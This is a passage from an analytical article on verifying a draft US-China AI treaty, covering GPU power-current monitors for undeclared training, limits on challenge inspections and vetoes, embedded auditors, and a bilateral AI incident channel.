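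In a follow-up using real hardware but only one chip, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing to an Nvidia H200. The monitor was trained to recognise the declared work and flag anything else. It caught at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained undeclared training. On the test day it caught all 188 training episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

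An alarm from this monitor means only that the work was undeclared. The monitor also sounded almost constantly during non-AI calculations, because nobody had declared them. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors have to investigate before anyone can call it a violation.

The monitor needs a recording of every kind of permitted work. When Kimpson left out the recording of an idle chip, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. Other faults in the recordings can make the monitor miss training. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recordings and then run some known training to check that the monitor detects it. An army would have to demonstrate each of its AI workloads to the inspectors, including many that would be secret, and probably do so again whenever its software changed.

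### Separating the signal from the secret

The War on the Rocks essay proposes a test called filterability for all of these methods. The evidence of compliance must be technically separable from any secrets the monitors happen to see, since a promise to ignore those secrets is not enough. The inspected state must also be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on.

By this test, the hash gateway does fairly well because the host sees every code that leaves. A power meter does less well because, although it cannot read files, it shows when a military cluster is busy, and a sudden increase might reveal that an operation is near. According to the essay, even a series of simple compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. Better AI could later extract more from the stored data. Monitors could reduce this risk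 by reporting only whether the readings passed and deleting them soon after, but they would then have less evidence if a dispute arose.

Human inspectors are the hardest to check, since no one can audit what they remember. This supports the draft treaty's preference for automated checks at secret sites. But according to the essay, it is still conjecture whether any system can meet the test against a determined state.

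### Who can block an inspection

When monitoring raises a suspicion, the draft treaty allows any member to request a challenge inspection. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This is much faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a host can keep inspectors out of the buildings for about five days. It is fast enough to stop an owner from removing thousands of chips unnoticed, but not from deleting records.

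An Executive Council decides by consensus whether to inspect. At first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block any inspection of its own sites, military or civilian. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, the accused state has no vote. The draft also gives the host a way to delay inspections, because the host and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors.

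Each council member can veto inspections and overrule the technical body's other decisions, so the United States or China could overturn an order to switch off its own unverified chips. Neither country could be found to have broken the treaty without its own agreement. Other countries would not have this protection, so the United States and China could together order an inspection of a French or Indian data centre. That might make France and India reluctant to join.

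The other side could infer little from a veto at a military site, because an innocent state might well use it too. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely mostly on their own intelligence, and the technical body must give both of them everything it learns. This information helps them form suspicions, but they may still have no peaceful way to settle one. The draft lets a state with credible evidence of a serious violation impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack the site. A mistaken suspicion becomes more dangerous if a state can block an inspection but its rival may respond with force.

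The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each member's territory. That may be enough for visits based on good intelligence, but not for following up every alarm from a power meter. If monitors ran the stricter daily test at 100 sites in one country, and each test had a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, they could expect about 37 false alarms a year.

An annual quota of inspections without a veto would be better. New START's quota worked this way, since neither side needed the other's agreement to each visit. The United States and China could accept fewer inspections at military sites and use managed access to protect what was inside. They may still insist on the veto, which could be why they were willing to sign. In that case, they should at least agree that if an inspection is blocked, the site's owner must switch off its chips until the two sides settle the matter,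 and that neither side can veto this rule.

### Embedded auditors as liaison

The draft also lets the United States and China place auditors inside selected organisations for long periods. It suggests placing them in projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research and in organisations that used to do AI research. These auditors are closer to liaison officers than to inspectors, because the draft does not say which rooms, files or computers they may examine. The inspectors who approve medium-sized training runs have much more power, because no such run can start without their written consent.

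An embedded auditor could notice that a research team had moved elsewhere, or ask about an unusual delivery on the day it arrived, without anyone having to make an accusation first. But the host would choose what the auditor saw, and might put its most secret work in another building. The Western missions in East Germany faced a similar limit, though they could at least drive around the edges of the closed areas.

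Under the draft, the auditors' findings would go into reports for the Executive Council that disclose as little sensitive information as possible. The two governments could agree that the host may remove specific secrets from a report but may not change its conclusions, and that the report must show where material was removed.

Redaction cannot protect a secret from an auditor who has already seen it. An American military laboratory would therefore have to restrict what a Chinese government auditor saw, and the auditor might miss the most important evidence. A neutral organisation, like the one that monitors the border zones in Sinai, could reduce this problem if both governments trusted its staff. But even neutral visitors would probably see very little at the most secret sites.

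### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have started with less intrusive measures. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said that some joint guardrails were necessary but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

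A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other could be useful before any treaty exists. If an AI system accidentally caused damage across a border, an early message might persuade the other government that it was not under attack. The nuclear risk reduction centres send similar messages about missile launches. The channel would give neither side a right to enter a data centre or verify the other's answers, so neither could use it to establish whether a military cluster is training a dangerous model.

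As part of a verification agreement, an incident channel could also carry questions about compliance. Under the draft treaty, a state that receives such a question must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. If a power meter at a base raised an alarm, for example, the other side could ask why. The host might answer that it had tested new software and offer to repeat the test while the meter was running. The other side could then compare the two recordings without entering the building.
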